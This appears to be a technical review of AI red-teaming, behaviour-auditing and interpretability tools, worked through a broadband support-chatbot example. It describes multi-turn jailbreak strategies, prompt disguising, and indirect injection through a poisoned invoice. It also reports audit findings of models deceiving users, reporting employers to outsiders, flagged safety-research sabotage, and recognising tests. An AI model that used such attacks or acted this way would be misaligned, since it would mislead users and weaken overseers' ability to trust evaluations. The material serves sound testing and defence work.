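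NVIDIA's *Reporting* describes the three files that a garak run produces: a full log, a browser-readable summary, and a "hit log" of the attempts that garak scored as successful. The hit log is the best place to start, because false alarms are easy to spot there. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) offers a first exercise for a team with an open-weight model and its own hardware.

garak can also compare the target's results with those of a reference set of recent models, which NVIDIA chooses to cover several sizes and providers. This helps with interpretation but can also be too comforting. If the chatbot fails 20% of the attempts in a probe where most models fail 60%, it is doing relatively well, and one attempt in five still works.

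Derczynski and colleagues, who built garak, call it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark, although CSET describes the tool as benchmark-style. Their reason is that users configure each run differently and the same output can be a failure in one setting and harmless in another. They argue that an organisation with no policy on what its model may do has no failures to detect. They also built in an adaptive attacker, a small model that converses with the target instead of sending prompts from a list. They fine-tuned it on conversations in which people had led a chatbot into toxic replies. In their tests, it drew toxic replies from all seven target models, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, as judged by a classifier.

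Still, most of the probes in that paper follow a set plan, and CSET's label fits how a newcomer would use them. The argument about policy matters in practice for the broadband company. A £500 refund is a failure only because the company set a £50 limit, and no general collection of attacks tests for that.

### PyRIT: one model attacks another

A customer who wants £500 will keep trying if the first message fails. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, can automate the follow-up messages. Microsoft's AI red team built it for its own work, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says it moved the team from fully manual probing to red-teaming with automated support.

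In a typical multi-turn attack, the tester writes an objective, such as getting a chatbot to refund £500, and an attacking model writes an opening message. Converters may then change the message by translating it, rephrasing it or placing the text on an image, and testers can apply several converters in sequence. The target replies, and a scorer checks whether the attack has met its objective. If it hasn't, the attacking model uses the reply to write another message, and the process repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit.

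The attacking model can follow different strategies, such as Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. All the parts are interchangeable, and the target can be something other than a model. To test the invoice attack, a tester can use a file store as the first target, put the poisoned document there, and use the chatbot that reads the document as the second target.

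This flexibility means more work for the user. In *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, a Microsoft engineer who posts as vsriramdas (2026) counts more than 70 converters and six attack strategies in PyRIT, but warns that it provides only the components and users must build the pipeline themselves.

The scorer has more influence here than in a simple scan because it also controls the attack. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) explains that a "true" score ends a multi-turn attack immediately. A false alarm on the third turn therefore records a false success and stops an attack that might have worked on the sixth. Longer conversations give the scorer more chances to make this mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten harmless replies is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Errors within one conversation probably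 aren't independent, so the real figure may be lower, but an error rate measured on single replies is still not a reliable estimate for whole conversations.

Automation also makes it easier to repeat the same test. Because a model's answers vary between runs, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends testing at scale, partly to estimate how likely a failure is. An attack that works one time in 100 will probably fail if a tester tries it once. But a fraudster can easily try it 100 times, and if the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

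### Promptfoo: attacks written for one application

Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, starts from a description of the application. A broadband company might write that its chatbot answers questions about accounts, may refund up to £50 and must never reveal one customer's details to another. The company also picks the kinds of failure to test for. A model uses this information to write attacks suited to the chatbot, and Promptfoo can disguise them or spread them over several turns. Promptfoo then sends the attacks to the chatbot, and a judge model usually decides whether each reply breaks the rules.

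The quality of the test therefore depends largely on the description. If it leaves out the refund limit, the software may never write an attack that includes a request for £500, and the judge has no basis for marking it as a failure if the chatbot pays. The team should also check whether the software writes and judges the attacks on the team's own computers or on an outside service, because the description and the replies may both be confidential.

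Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recommends Promptfoo for teams that want to run tests in continuous integration, which automatically checks software whenever a programmer changes it. If someone rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions to make it friendlier, the change might also make it more willing to bend the refund rule. An automatic test might catch that before customers do.

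Comparing success rates between runs requires using the same attacks each time. If the tool writes new ones for each run, a rise in the success rate may mean only that the new attacks were better. It makes sense to save one set and rerun it after each change, and to try a fresh set every month or so to look for new problems.

### Giskard, DeepTeam, AI-Infra-Guard and AgentDojo

Giskard is a testing library from a company of the same name, which also sells a red-teaming platform. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) explains how an earlier version worked. The user described the target, one model wrote requirements for a proper reply, another wrote attacks, and a judge model checked the replies against the requirements. This helps adapt a test to one product, but a bad requirement can make its results wrong. In one case,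 the target correctly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but Giskard counted the refusal as a failure because it didn't meet a generated requirement to offer users a way to report problems.

DeepTeam is a Python library for red-teaming models and agents. It comes from the makers of DeepEval and will suit programmers who already use that harness.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard covers more of the software around the model. It can red-team an agent, and it also scans add-on skills and the servers that connect an agent to other programs, and checks the infrastructure for publicly known security flaws. Such a flaw could let an attacker into the broadband company's systems without having to trick the model. According to Agent Security Index, the project warns that the scanner's web interface has no authentication and so should not be exposed to the internet.

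AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, is a benchmark for the invoice problem. An agent gets an ordinary task in a simulated environment, such as dealing with email or paying a bill, and some of the data it has to read contains instructions from an attacker. AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Both results matter, because an agent that refused to open any email would avoid hidden instructions but couldn't do its job. The checks run as code on the simulated environment, so they don't depend on a judge model's reading of the conversation. Because the tasks differ from the broadband company's own, a good result would mainly help it choose a model or a defence.

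| Tool | What it suits | Where the attacks come from | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Known tricks against a model or chatbot | Mostly fixed collections of prompts | Apache-2.0 |
| PyRIT | A persistent attacker over many turns | An attacking model and converters that the team scripts | MIT |
| Promptfoo | Misuse of one particular application | A model that works from a description | MIT |
| Giskard | Misuse of one particular application | Fixed prompts, and models that work from a description | Apache-2.0 |
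| DeepTeam | Tests of models and agents written in Python | Mostly a model | Apache-2.0 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Attacks on an agent and the software around it | Attack prompts and scans for known flaws | Apache-2.0 |
| AgentDojo | Instructions hidden in data that an agent reads | Fixed tasks with planted instructions | MIT |

The broadband company could reasonably begin with Promptfoo for the refund rule and PyRIT for the invoice. It could also run garak as an easy extra check on the underlying model. The 400 support questions are a better test for wrong advice about contracts than any of the seven tools.

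### Four scanners compared in 2024

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research ran the 2024 versions of garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models. CyberSecEval mainly tests models that write code. One of its tests gives the model the ten lines before a known insecure passage, then uses a set of rules from security experts to check whether the model's continuation is also insecure.

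The researchers used about 5,000 attack prompts and labelled more than a thousand replies by hand to measure how often each scanner's own scorer was wrong. The table gives their results for jailbreak attacks.

| Scanner | How it scored | Jailbreak prompts | Reported success, Command R | Reported success, GPT-4o | Scorer error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly string matching | 802 | 73.0% | 55.0% | 16.8% |
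| CyberSecEval | Mostly pattern matching | 251 | 50.9% | 48.6% | 14.3% |
| PyRIT | Judge model | 310 | 8.0% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Giskard | Mostly judge models | 90 | 56.7% | 7.8% | 3.1% |

The reported success rate of attacks on GPT-4o was 55% with one tool and under 8% with another. The difference between models also depended on the tool. Command R looked about seven times as vulnerable as GPT-4o with Giskard, but almost equally vulnerable with PyRIT. An attack success rate is therefore close to meaningless without the name of the tool and its settings.

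The scorers made enough mistakes to affect the results. The worst case was garak's 26% error for one group of attacks on Command R, which Brokman and colleagues say corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They rank PyRIT's scorers as the most reliable, but some of the figures behind that ranking look like misprints. Their table gives an error of 0.1% for a set of 20 PyRIT attacks, where a single mistake would amount to 5%.

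Their examples show that many of the errors were simple. One scorer treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak detector looked for a certain label followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the model left out the colon. Judge models made odder mistakes. In one conversation, the target refused and then gave the forbidden information in the same reply. The judge identified the information as harmful but ruled that any refusal in the reply meant the attack had failed.

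Brokman and colleagues suggest that regulators set minimum accuracy standards for scorers. If a scanner's scorer fell below the minimum for a type of attack, the scanner would not qualify as a test for that attack, even if it included plenty of suitable prompts. This seems a good rule for private buyers too.

The comparison is now mostly out of date. In 2024, garak's probes were only in English, but NVIDIA now documents translation support. PyRIT reached version 1.0 in July 2026 and dropped its older APIs, so the consultancy Rubinlake warns in its review, *PyRIT Assess*, that scripts and stored results from earlier versions need migration.

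Both projects have also started to publish the accuracy figures that CSET couldn't find. NVIDIA's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how garak's developers test detectors on labelled replies and sort the detectors into five tiers, from "excellent" to "critical". They have not tested every detector, and other language models supplied some of the labels. For PyRIT, Song describes how Microsoft's red team and outside experts spent months collecting and grading several hundred examples by hand. PyRIT stores a separate accuracy record for each combination of judge model, instructions and settings such as temperature, because changing any of these can alter the scores.

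### Correcting an attack success rate

Once a team knows how often its scorer is wrong, it can correct the reported success rate. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 attempts and 500 of them (5%) succeed. If the scorer catches 90% of the successes (450) and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 failures (475), the tool reports 925 successes. The reported rate is then 9.25%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged attempts are false alarms.

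The false alarms dominate because far more attacks fail than succeed, so a scorer that is right about 95% of the time can still badly overestimate how vulnerable a fairly robust system is.

To reverse the calculation, let t be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the scorer finds and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The reported rate r is then

r = s × t + f × (1 − t)

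and solving for t gives

t = (r − f) / (s − f)

With the figures above, the formula gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, which is the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction depends heavily on f, which the team has to estimate from replies that people have labelled. Suppose the 5% came from 200 failed attempts, of which the scorer wrongly flagged 10. The 95% interval for f then runs from about 2% to 8%. The corrected success rate would be 8.2% with f at 2% and 1.5% with f at 8%. The correction removes a bias, but 200 labels are too few to estimate a rate this low precisely. If the formula returns a negative number, the scorer's error rate was probably measured on replies unlike those in the scan, or the true rate is too close to zero for the scorer to measure.

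Real scorers can be worse than the one in this example. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for several PyRIT scorers on human-labelled replies, and the table shows three that use GPT-4o as the judge. The first checks only whether the reply is a refusal and counts everything else as a success. The other two check directly whether a condition is true of the reply, and presumably differ in their instructions. The third column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, and the last applies the formula for r to a system where 5% of attacks really succeed.

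| PyRIT scorer | Successes found | Failures wrongly flagged | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal check | 96% | 28% | 32% |
| Direct question, version 1 | 70% | 8% | 11% |
| Direct question, version 2 | 55% | 8% | 10% |

The 32% may be too pessimistic. A refusal check mostly fails on replies that are neither refusals nor harmful, such as off-topic answers, and a real scan may produce fewer of those than the labelled set contains. This possible difference is a reason to measure the scorer on the system under test instead of relying on a published figure.

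A simpler option is for the broadband company to read all 925 flagged replies. Two people could do this in a few days, and it would remove the false alarms without any formula. Missed successes are harder to find, because there are only 50 among the 9,075 unflagged replies, and a random sample of 500 would contain about three. The refusal check suits manual review because it misses few successes and people can sort out the false alarms. It would be a very poor choice for an automatic count where nobody reads the replies.

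### What a clean scan leaves open

Suppose the company fixes its chatbot, repeats the 10,000 attempts and gets a report with no successes. It should first check whether the scan worked. The scorer in the example wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts as successes, so the report should contain about 500 false alarms even if the chatbot resisted every attempt. The chatbot's server might have been down, leaving the tool to score 10,000 error messages.

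If the scan worked and the scorer is accurate, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 3 divided by the number of attempts, here 0.03%. But this limit applies only to attacks like those in the scan, and real attackers can download the same tool, see what it tries and try something else. Developers can read the public list of attacks too, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that fixed sets of prompts become less representative as people fix the particular problems they contain.

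A scan of the model also doesn't cover the rest of the system. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not deal with problems such as code execution or weak access controls, and that nobody can list all the vulnerabilities of even a single model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red-teaming only a small part of the tools that AI safety and security require. It also recommends that red teams question an organisation's governance and the assumptions behind a design from its earliest stages. For the broadband company, such a team might ask why the chatbot can look up the address of a customer who isn't in the conversation. Removing that access would stop the invoice attack however well someone wrote the hidden instructions, but a prompt scanner would not identify this fix.

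People who run these scans regularly reply, with good reason, that even an incomplete scan can catch regressions, which are faults that return or appear after a change. Agent Security Index advises buyers to look for tools that can run on every release instead of once a year, and vsriramdas describes using PyRIT's results to block a release. Scorer errors do less harm when comparing runs, provided the error rates stay about the same. If the true success rate falls from 5% to 1%, the reported rate in the example falls from 9.25% to 5.85%. Both reported rates are too high, and the drop between them understates the improvement, but they still show that the success rate fell.

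That condition may not hold. A new model may refuse in a different style that the old scorer misreads, or an update to the tool may change the scorer itself. The company should keep the tool version, the judge model and the judge's instructions fixed, and rescore a few dozen labelled replies whenever any of them changes. It should also keep every attack that has ever worked and rerun each one several times before a release. It doesn't need a judge model for the refund attacks because it can check the fake refund service.

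## Auditing behaviour with AI auditors and reading transcripts

The fake refund service records whether the chatbot paid out money, but not whether it was honest with the customer. Suppose a refund fails with an error message and the customer asks if the money is on its way. The chatbot might admit the failure, invent a reference number, or say that the refund should arrive soon. That last answer could be a lie, a guess or a misreading of the error. Checking it against a list of correct answers can't show which, so someone has to read the conversation, including the chatbot's calls to the refund service.

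Flattery and help with misuse are both hard to test for because they depend on context. A chatbot may correct a customer's mistake about his contract once, then give in after his fifth angry message. Instructions for resetting a router password are useful to the router's owner but harmful if a neighbour uses them. Testing for such behaviour requires conversations that adapt to what the model does. Writing them by hand and reading the results is slow, so developers have built tools in which other models do most of the writing and reading.

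### One audit in Petri

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) is the best-known of these tools. Anthropic built it on Inspect and released it in October 2025.

A person first writes a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of the scenario and how to run it. The broadband company might write: "Play a customer who is owed £30. Give the target a refund tool, make the tool fail, and then ask twice whether the money has gone through." Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) advises users to be this specific because current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios.

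An auditor model then runs the scenario. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the customer and defines the refund tool. When the target calls that tool, the auditor makes up the reply, and no refund software runs. The auditor can also write the opening words of the target's answer, or roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach.

Next, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as user deception and self-preservation. The judge must pick out relevant quotations before it writes its summary. Anthropic found that this made it much less likely to invent details. Users can change the dimensions, and the company would want one for false statements about refunds.

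Finally, a person sorts the transcripts by score and reads the worst ones. In this example, the reader should check that the tool returned an error and that the chatbot received it before promising the money.

Rollbacks make the results harder to count, because one audit can contain several conversations that branch from the same opening. If a target lies in 5% of conversations and the auditor tries eight independent branches, about a third of audits will contain a lie. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between whether a behaviour occurred on the last branch, whether it occurred on any branch, and the share of branches on which it occurred. Readers need to know which of these measures a published rate uses in order to interpret it.

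### The release study of 14 models

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both auditor and judge. Each auditor ran every seed instruction once on each target, which produced 555 transcripts per target, and all five judges scored every transcript.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most dimensions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning, most often in extreme scenarios.

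Several models also tried to report their fictional employers to outsiders. The researchers read transcripts of this behaviour, listed possible causes and tested each by changing the scenarios. Models were more likely to report wrongdoing when they worked autonomously, and less likely when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved. Some tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents described the water as safe. They may have been following a familiar kind of story. If so, their behaviour in a dramatic scenario is a poor guide to what they would do in ordinary work.

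Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, since many scenarios don't try to elicit the behaviour being scored. If only 10 of the 111 scenarios tempted a model to deceive, a model that scored 1 (the worst) in those ten and 0 in the rest would average 0.09. Comparisons between models are more informative, but they also depend on the choice of scenarios. Using 25 pairs of auditor and judge evens out some of their quirks but doesn't add any scenarios, and Anthropic describes its 111 as rough starting points.

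Kimi K2's scores are harder to interpret because it often got the format of its tool calls wrong when Anthropic accessed it through an outside hosting service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was in a test, so Anthropic expects its scores in the more implausible scenarios to be slightly too low.

### Bloom: measuring one behaviour

If Petri finds one conversation in which the chatbot falsely promises a refund, the company will want to know how often this happens. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, is designed to measure this. It tests a single behaviour in many scenarios, rather than the wide range of behaviours that Petri covers.

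Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the user's description of the behaviour, and any example transcripts, and works out in detail what to look for.
2. **Ideation.** It writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, each with a simulated user and a set of instructions for the target.
3. **Rollout.** An agent runs the scenarios, playing the user and making up the tool results. It can't roll conversations back.
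4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. In their own demonstration, Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model. They say the work took only a few days.

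Bloom's developers also compared its judge with human ratings by labelling 40 transcripts themselves and having 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as the humans), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. This is good agreement, but the estimates are imprecise with only 40 transcripts, and a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's correlation at roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The developers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that these two Claude models made, so other judges may have been at a disadvantage.

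Correlation also doesn't show whether the threshold is in the right place. A judge that scored every transcript one point too high would have the same correlation but overstate the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by grouping the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 and the humans agreed most consistently on the low and high groups.

Another test of Bloom used models instructed to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful, with those instructions hidden from the judge. Bloom separated the instructed models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

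Bloom's results depend heavily on its settings. The model instructed to grow more cheerful scored about 6 points above the ordinary one when Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only about 1 point above it when GPT-5 ran the same scenarios. In a study of models' bias towards themselves when judging, changing how much the evaluating model reasoned changed much of the ranking, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to publish their configuration with every result. They also advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a task is complete, because the judge may not be able to tell.

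### What changed in Petri 3.0

Petri's third version came out in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit. According to Anthropic, the biggest architectural change was splitting the auditor and the target into separate components. Earlier versions were awkward to use on anything other than a model whose instructions and tools the auditor had written. A programmer at the broadband company can now write a custom target that runs the complete chatbot.

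Bloom now works as a front end to Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, it turns a description of a behaviour into seed instructions and a scoring guide, which Petri's auditor and judge then use to run the evaluation. Bloom includes more than 20 built-in behaviours.

The third addition, Dish, is itself a custom target. It runs the target model inside a real coding agent, either Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, so the model gets that product's actual system prompt (its standing instructions) and tool definitions. The tool results are still mostly fictional. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that when the target runs a command or opens a file, Dish intercepts the call and the auditor writes the result.

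Coding agents also insert details of their surroundings into the conversation, such as the date and the current folder. These would reveal the test machine, so Dish lets the auditor rewrite them to fit the scenario. But the auditor can no longer write the system prompt, invent tools or begin the target's answers. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* recommends plain Petri for testing a specific hypothesis and Dish for estimating how a deployed coding agent would behave. Dish has no ready-made setup for a support chatbot.

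Judge models sometimes refuse to score a transcript. Since version 3.0.6, Petri has kept these transcripts without a score, according to Meridian Labs. Judges seem most likely to refuse when the content is especially harmful, so average scores may leave out some of the worst cases, which is a good reason to read the unscored transcripts first.

### Searching transcripts with Scout and Docent

A few hundred audits produce more text than a small team can read, and the judge scores only the dimensions chosen beforehand. Inspect Scout and Docent help users search the transcripts for other things afterwards. They also work on transcripts from ordinary evaluations.

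In Scout, a user writes a scanner, which can be a question for a judge model or a simple text pattern. Scout runs it on every transcript and returns a table of results, with explanations that point to the relevant messages. The broadband company could first use a text pattern to find every conversation in which the refund service returned an error, then ask a judge model whether the chatbot had claimed success in any of them. The text search is exact and takes little compute, and the judge model makes fewer mistakes overall because it has far fewer transcripts to assess.

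Docent, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, suits users who don't yet know exactly what they are looking for. They describe a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent gave up too early", and a model searches the transcripts for matches and links each one to the relevant passage. Docent can then group similar matches. The groups might show that the agent usually gave up after trying to use the same broken tool, in which case the fault lies with the test rather than the model being tested.

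Both tools produce candidate findings that people still have to check. In UK AISI's audits, Souly and colleagues used an extended version of Petri to test whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. A judge model flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of the flagged transcripts and concluded that all of them were false alarms, mainly because the target had taken a shortcut and given a reasonable justification for it.

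A reader should therefore read both the flagged passage and the messages before it, checking whether the target had the relevant information, whether the auditor pushed it into the behaviour, and whether the auditor contradicted itself when making up a tool result. If the finding still holds, the next step is to rerun the scenario several times.

The judge can miss cases too. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports no egregious scheming in 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for code sabotage. By the rule of thumb for clean scans, the true rate in similar scenarios could still be up to about 2%, or higher if the judge failed to recognise sabotage. Researchers can test an auditing method for misses by trying it on models with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each with an implanted behaviour,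 such as a hidden loyalty, that it doesn't disclose when asked.

### Scenarios that look like tests

The most serious objection to these audits is that the target model may detect that it is being tested. In one transcript from Petri's release, the messages were dated 2024, so a model trained on later data could tell the conversation wasn't live. Anthropic also found that the simulated users wrote "genuine" 183 times as often as real people and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message.

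The simplest way to measure the problem is to count how often targets mention that they might be in a test. In the UK AISI audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning.

A second measure, the realism win rate, uses a judge model that compares an audit transcript with one from real use and has to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. This measure doesn't depend on what the target mentions, but it probably overstates the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked to may not do so unprompted.

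Developers have tried several ways to make audits more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and researchers revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. The realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted the target to cheat on an impossible programming task.

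*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested Dish and critique refinement, in which the auditor drafts several versions of each message and a copy of the target criticises them and picks the most realistic. The table shows the realism win rates. Their starting points differ because the two methods used different sets of scenarios.

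| Target | Plain Petri, general scenarios | With critique refinement | Plain Petri, coding scenarios | With Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

These gains are modest for every target except Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic says in its announcement that Dish makes the setup far more realistic. Only the Dish results for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and Dish did not reduce how often targets mentioned being tested. Critique refinement did, but it also made the auditor stray from its seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. These figures can't be compared directly with the 32.8% above, which came from a different judge and different real transcripts.

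Some clues come from the task itself, so a better simulation can't remove them. Souly and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code, and on everyday coding tasks the best model they tested could tell its transcripts from real ones only 62% of the time. But the same models still recognised the sabotage scenarios. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, Kissane and colleagues found a win rate near zero even with real prompts and tools. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real prompts and tools to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

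Souly and colleagues reply that this kind of suspicion is less of a problem if the same task would also raise it in real use. There is some evidence that it would, since Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than other real conversations. The reply is weaker for situations that rarely arise in practice, such as an opportunity to escape from a laboratory. The broadband company has less reason to worry about this, since failed refunds are routine.

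It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5's cheating when the audits became more realistic. With critique refinement, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. Recognition may not explain these shifts, because the more realistic audits were also longer and subtler. Unrealistic tests can exaggerate a model's faults as well as hide them. GPT-5.5's bad scores in plain Petri came largely from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator when the scenario gave it nobody else to contact, and the realistic audits seldom put it in that situation.

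Making audits more realistic also takes money from other uses. When Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on much longer audits with rollbacks, they found more concerning behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic. A team still looking for faults should probably spend its budget on more attempts, while realism is worth more to a team that wants to rely on a clean result.

### When the judge and the target share a developer

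Anthropic built Petri, tuned its judge's instructions for Claude Opus 4.1, and then reported that an Anthropic model had tied for first place. The 25 pairings in the release study allow a partial check of whether judges favour models from their own developer. As a judge, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI targets as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with them about other developers' models. Anthropic calls the evidence of such bias slight, and GPT-5 is the only example it describes. The two Claude judges agreed with each other more than any other pair did, so their ratings were less independent than those of two unrelated judges would have been.

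*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judge models favour models from their own family even when they score against a written guide, which is how Petri's judges score. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that agreement between a judge and a related target therefore can't count as independent verification.

The bias may come partly from telling the judge who wrote something. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of constraints for stories, which carried no trace of any model's writing style. The judges didn't favour their own selections when these were unlabelled. With labels added, they raised the scores of anything labelled as their own and lowered the rest, even if the labels were false. Removing names from audit transcripts is easy, but it may not be enough, because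 the transcripts still contain the model's style.

Anthropic's main response has been to use models from several developers. The Petri 2.0 study used auditors from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judges from those two companies and Google. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces a bias but does not remove it. If one judge scores models from its own developer 0.3 too low for misalignment, the average is still 0.1 too low, so it is better to publish each judge's scores separately. Moving Petri to Meridian Labs may make the tool's development more neutral, but users still choose which models act as auditor and judge.

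Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings is a more direct check. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand to choose a judge for scoring mentions of testing. They found that judges did better when they scored one dimension at a time, whereas Petri scores them all together by default. They did not check the judges' other scores against human labels. The broadband company could have two employees label 50 refund conversations, including some that the judge had passed, without seeing the judge's scores.

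## Looking inside a model: interpretability tools

The broadband company's chatbot still won't tell customers how to kill a frozen process on a router. A tool such as Docent can find similar refusals in the transcripts. Interpretability tools examine what the model does between reading the question and starting its answer, which the transcripts don't show.

A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Within a layer, attention components move information between tokens, and components called MLPs transform each token's list separately. Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google that many researchers use in interpretability work, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token. A 20-token question therefore produces about 1.2 million numbers, even counting only each token's list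 after each layer. Interpretability tools record these numbers, called activations, change them, or try to turn them into something a person can read.

### Access to a model's internals

Most interpretability tools need open weights because commercial APIs don't expose activations, so users need enough hardware to run the model themselves. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB of GPU memory before the experiment starts. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, which is more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold.

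People without such hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a remote service that keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs experiments on them for many researchers at once (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). Users write their experiments on a laptop with the nnsight library, and the service returns only the values they request. In the developers' tests, NDIF was faster than using their own cluster for models with at least 3 billion parameters. NDIF can't offer GPT or Claude because their owners keep the weights secret, but the developers argue that those companies could run a similar service without releasing the weights.

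These barriers have affected which models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used models that score below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. The choice has since widened, and Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, now lists models such as Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These models are still weaker than the leading closed models, and a mechanism found in one model may not exist in another.

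### SHAP and Captum: which inputs mattered

SHAP and Captum are mainly used for input attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction but doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it. They suit classifiers, such as a model that predicts which broadband customers will cancel.

SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value. Suppose a model gives the average customer a 10% chance of cancelling. For one customer, adding the fact that her contract is about to end raises the prediction to 30%, adding the fact that she complained last month raises it to 20%, and adding both raises it to 60%. The contract adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after the complaint, so SHAP assigns it the average, 30 points. The same method assigns the complaint 20 points. Together they account for the whole rise from 10% to 60%. With dozens of inputs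 there are too many orders to try, so SHAP usually approximates the averages.

The most general version of SHAP needs only the model's predictions, so it works on closed models too. Captum, a library for models built in the PyTorch framework, mostly uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. It therefore usually needs the model's weights. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that Captum isn't limited to one type of data, while several similar libraries handle only text or only images.

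Input attribution might show that the word "kill" contributed most to the chatbot's refusal. It wouldn't show whether the model had misclassified the question as a threat or had learned to refuse sentences containing that word.

### Reading and changing activations

TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene let users attach their own code to chosen points in a model to record or replace the activations there. In TransformerLens, for example, one command runs a prompt and returns the output along with activations from every layer.

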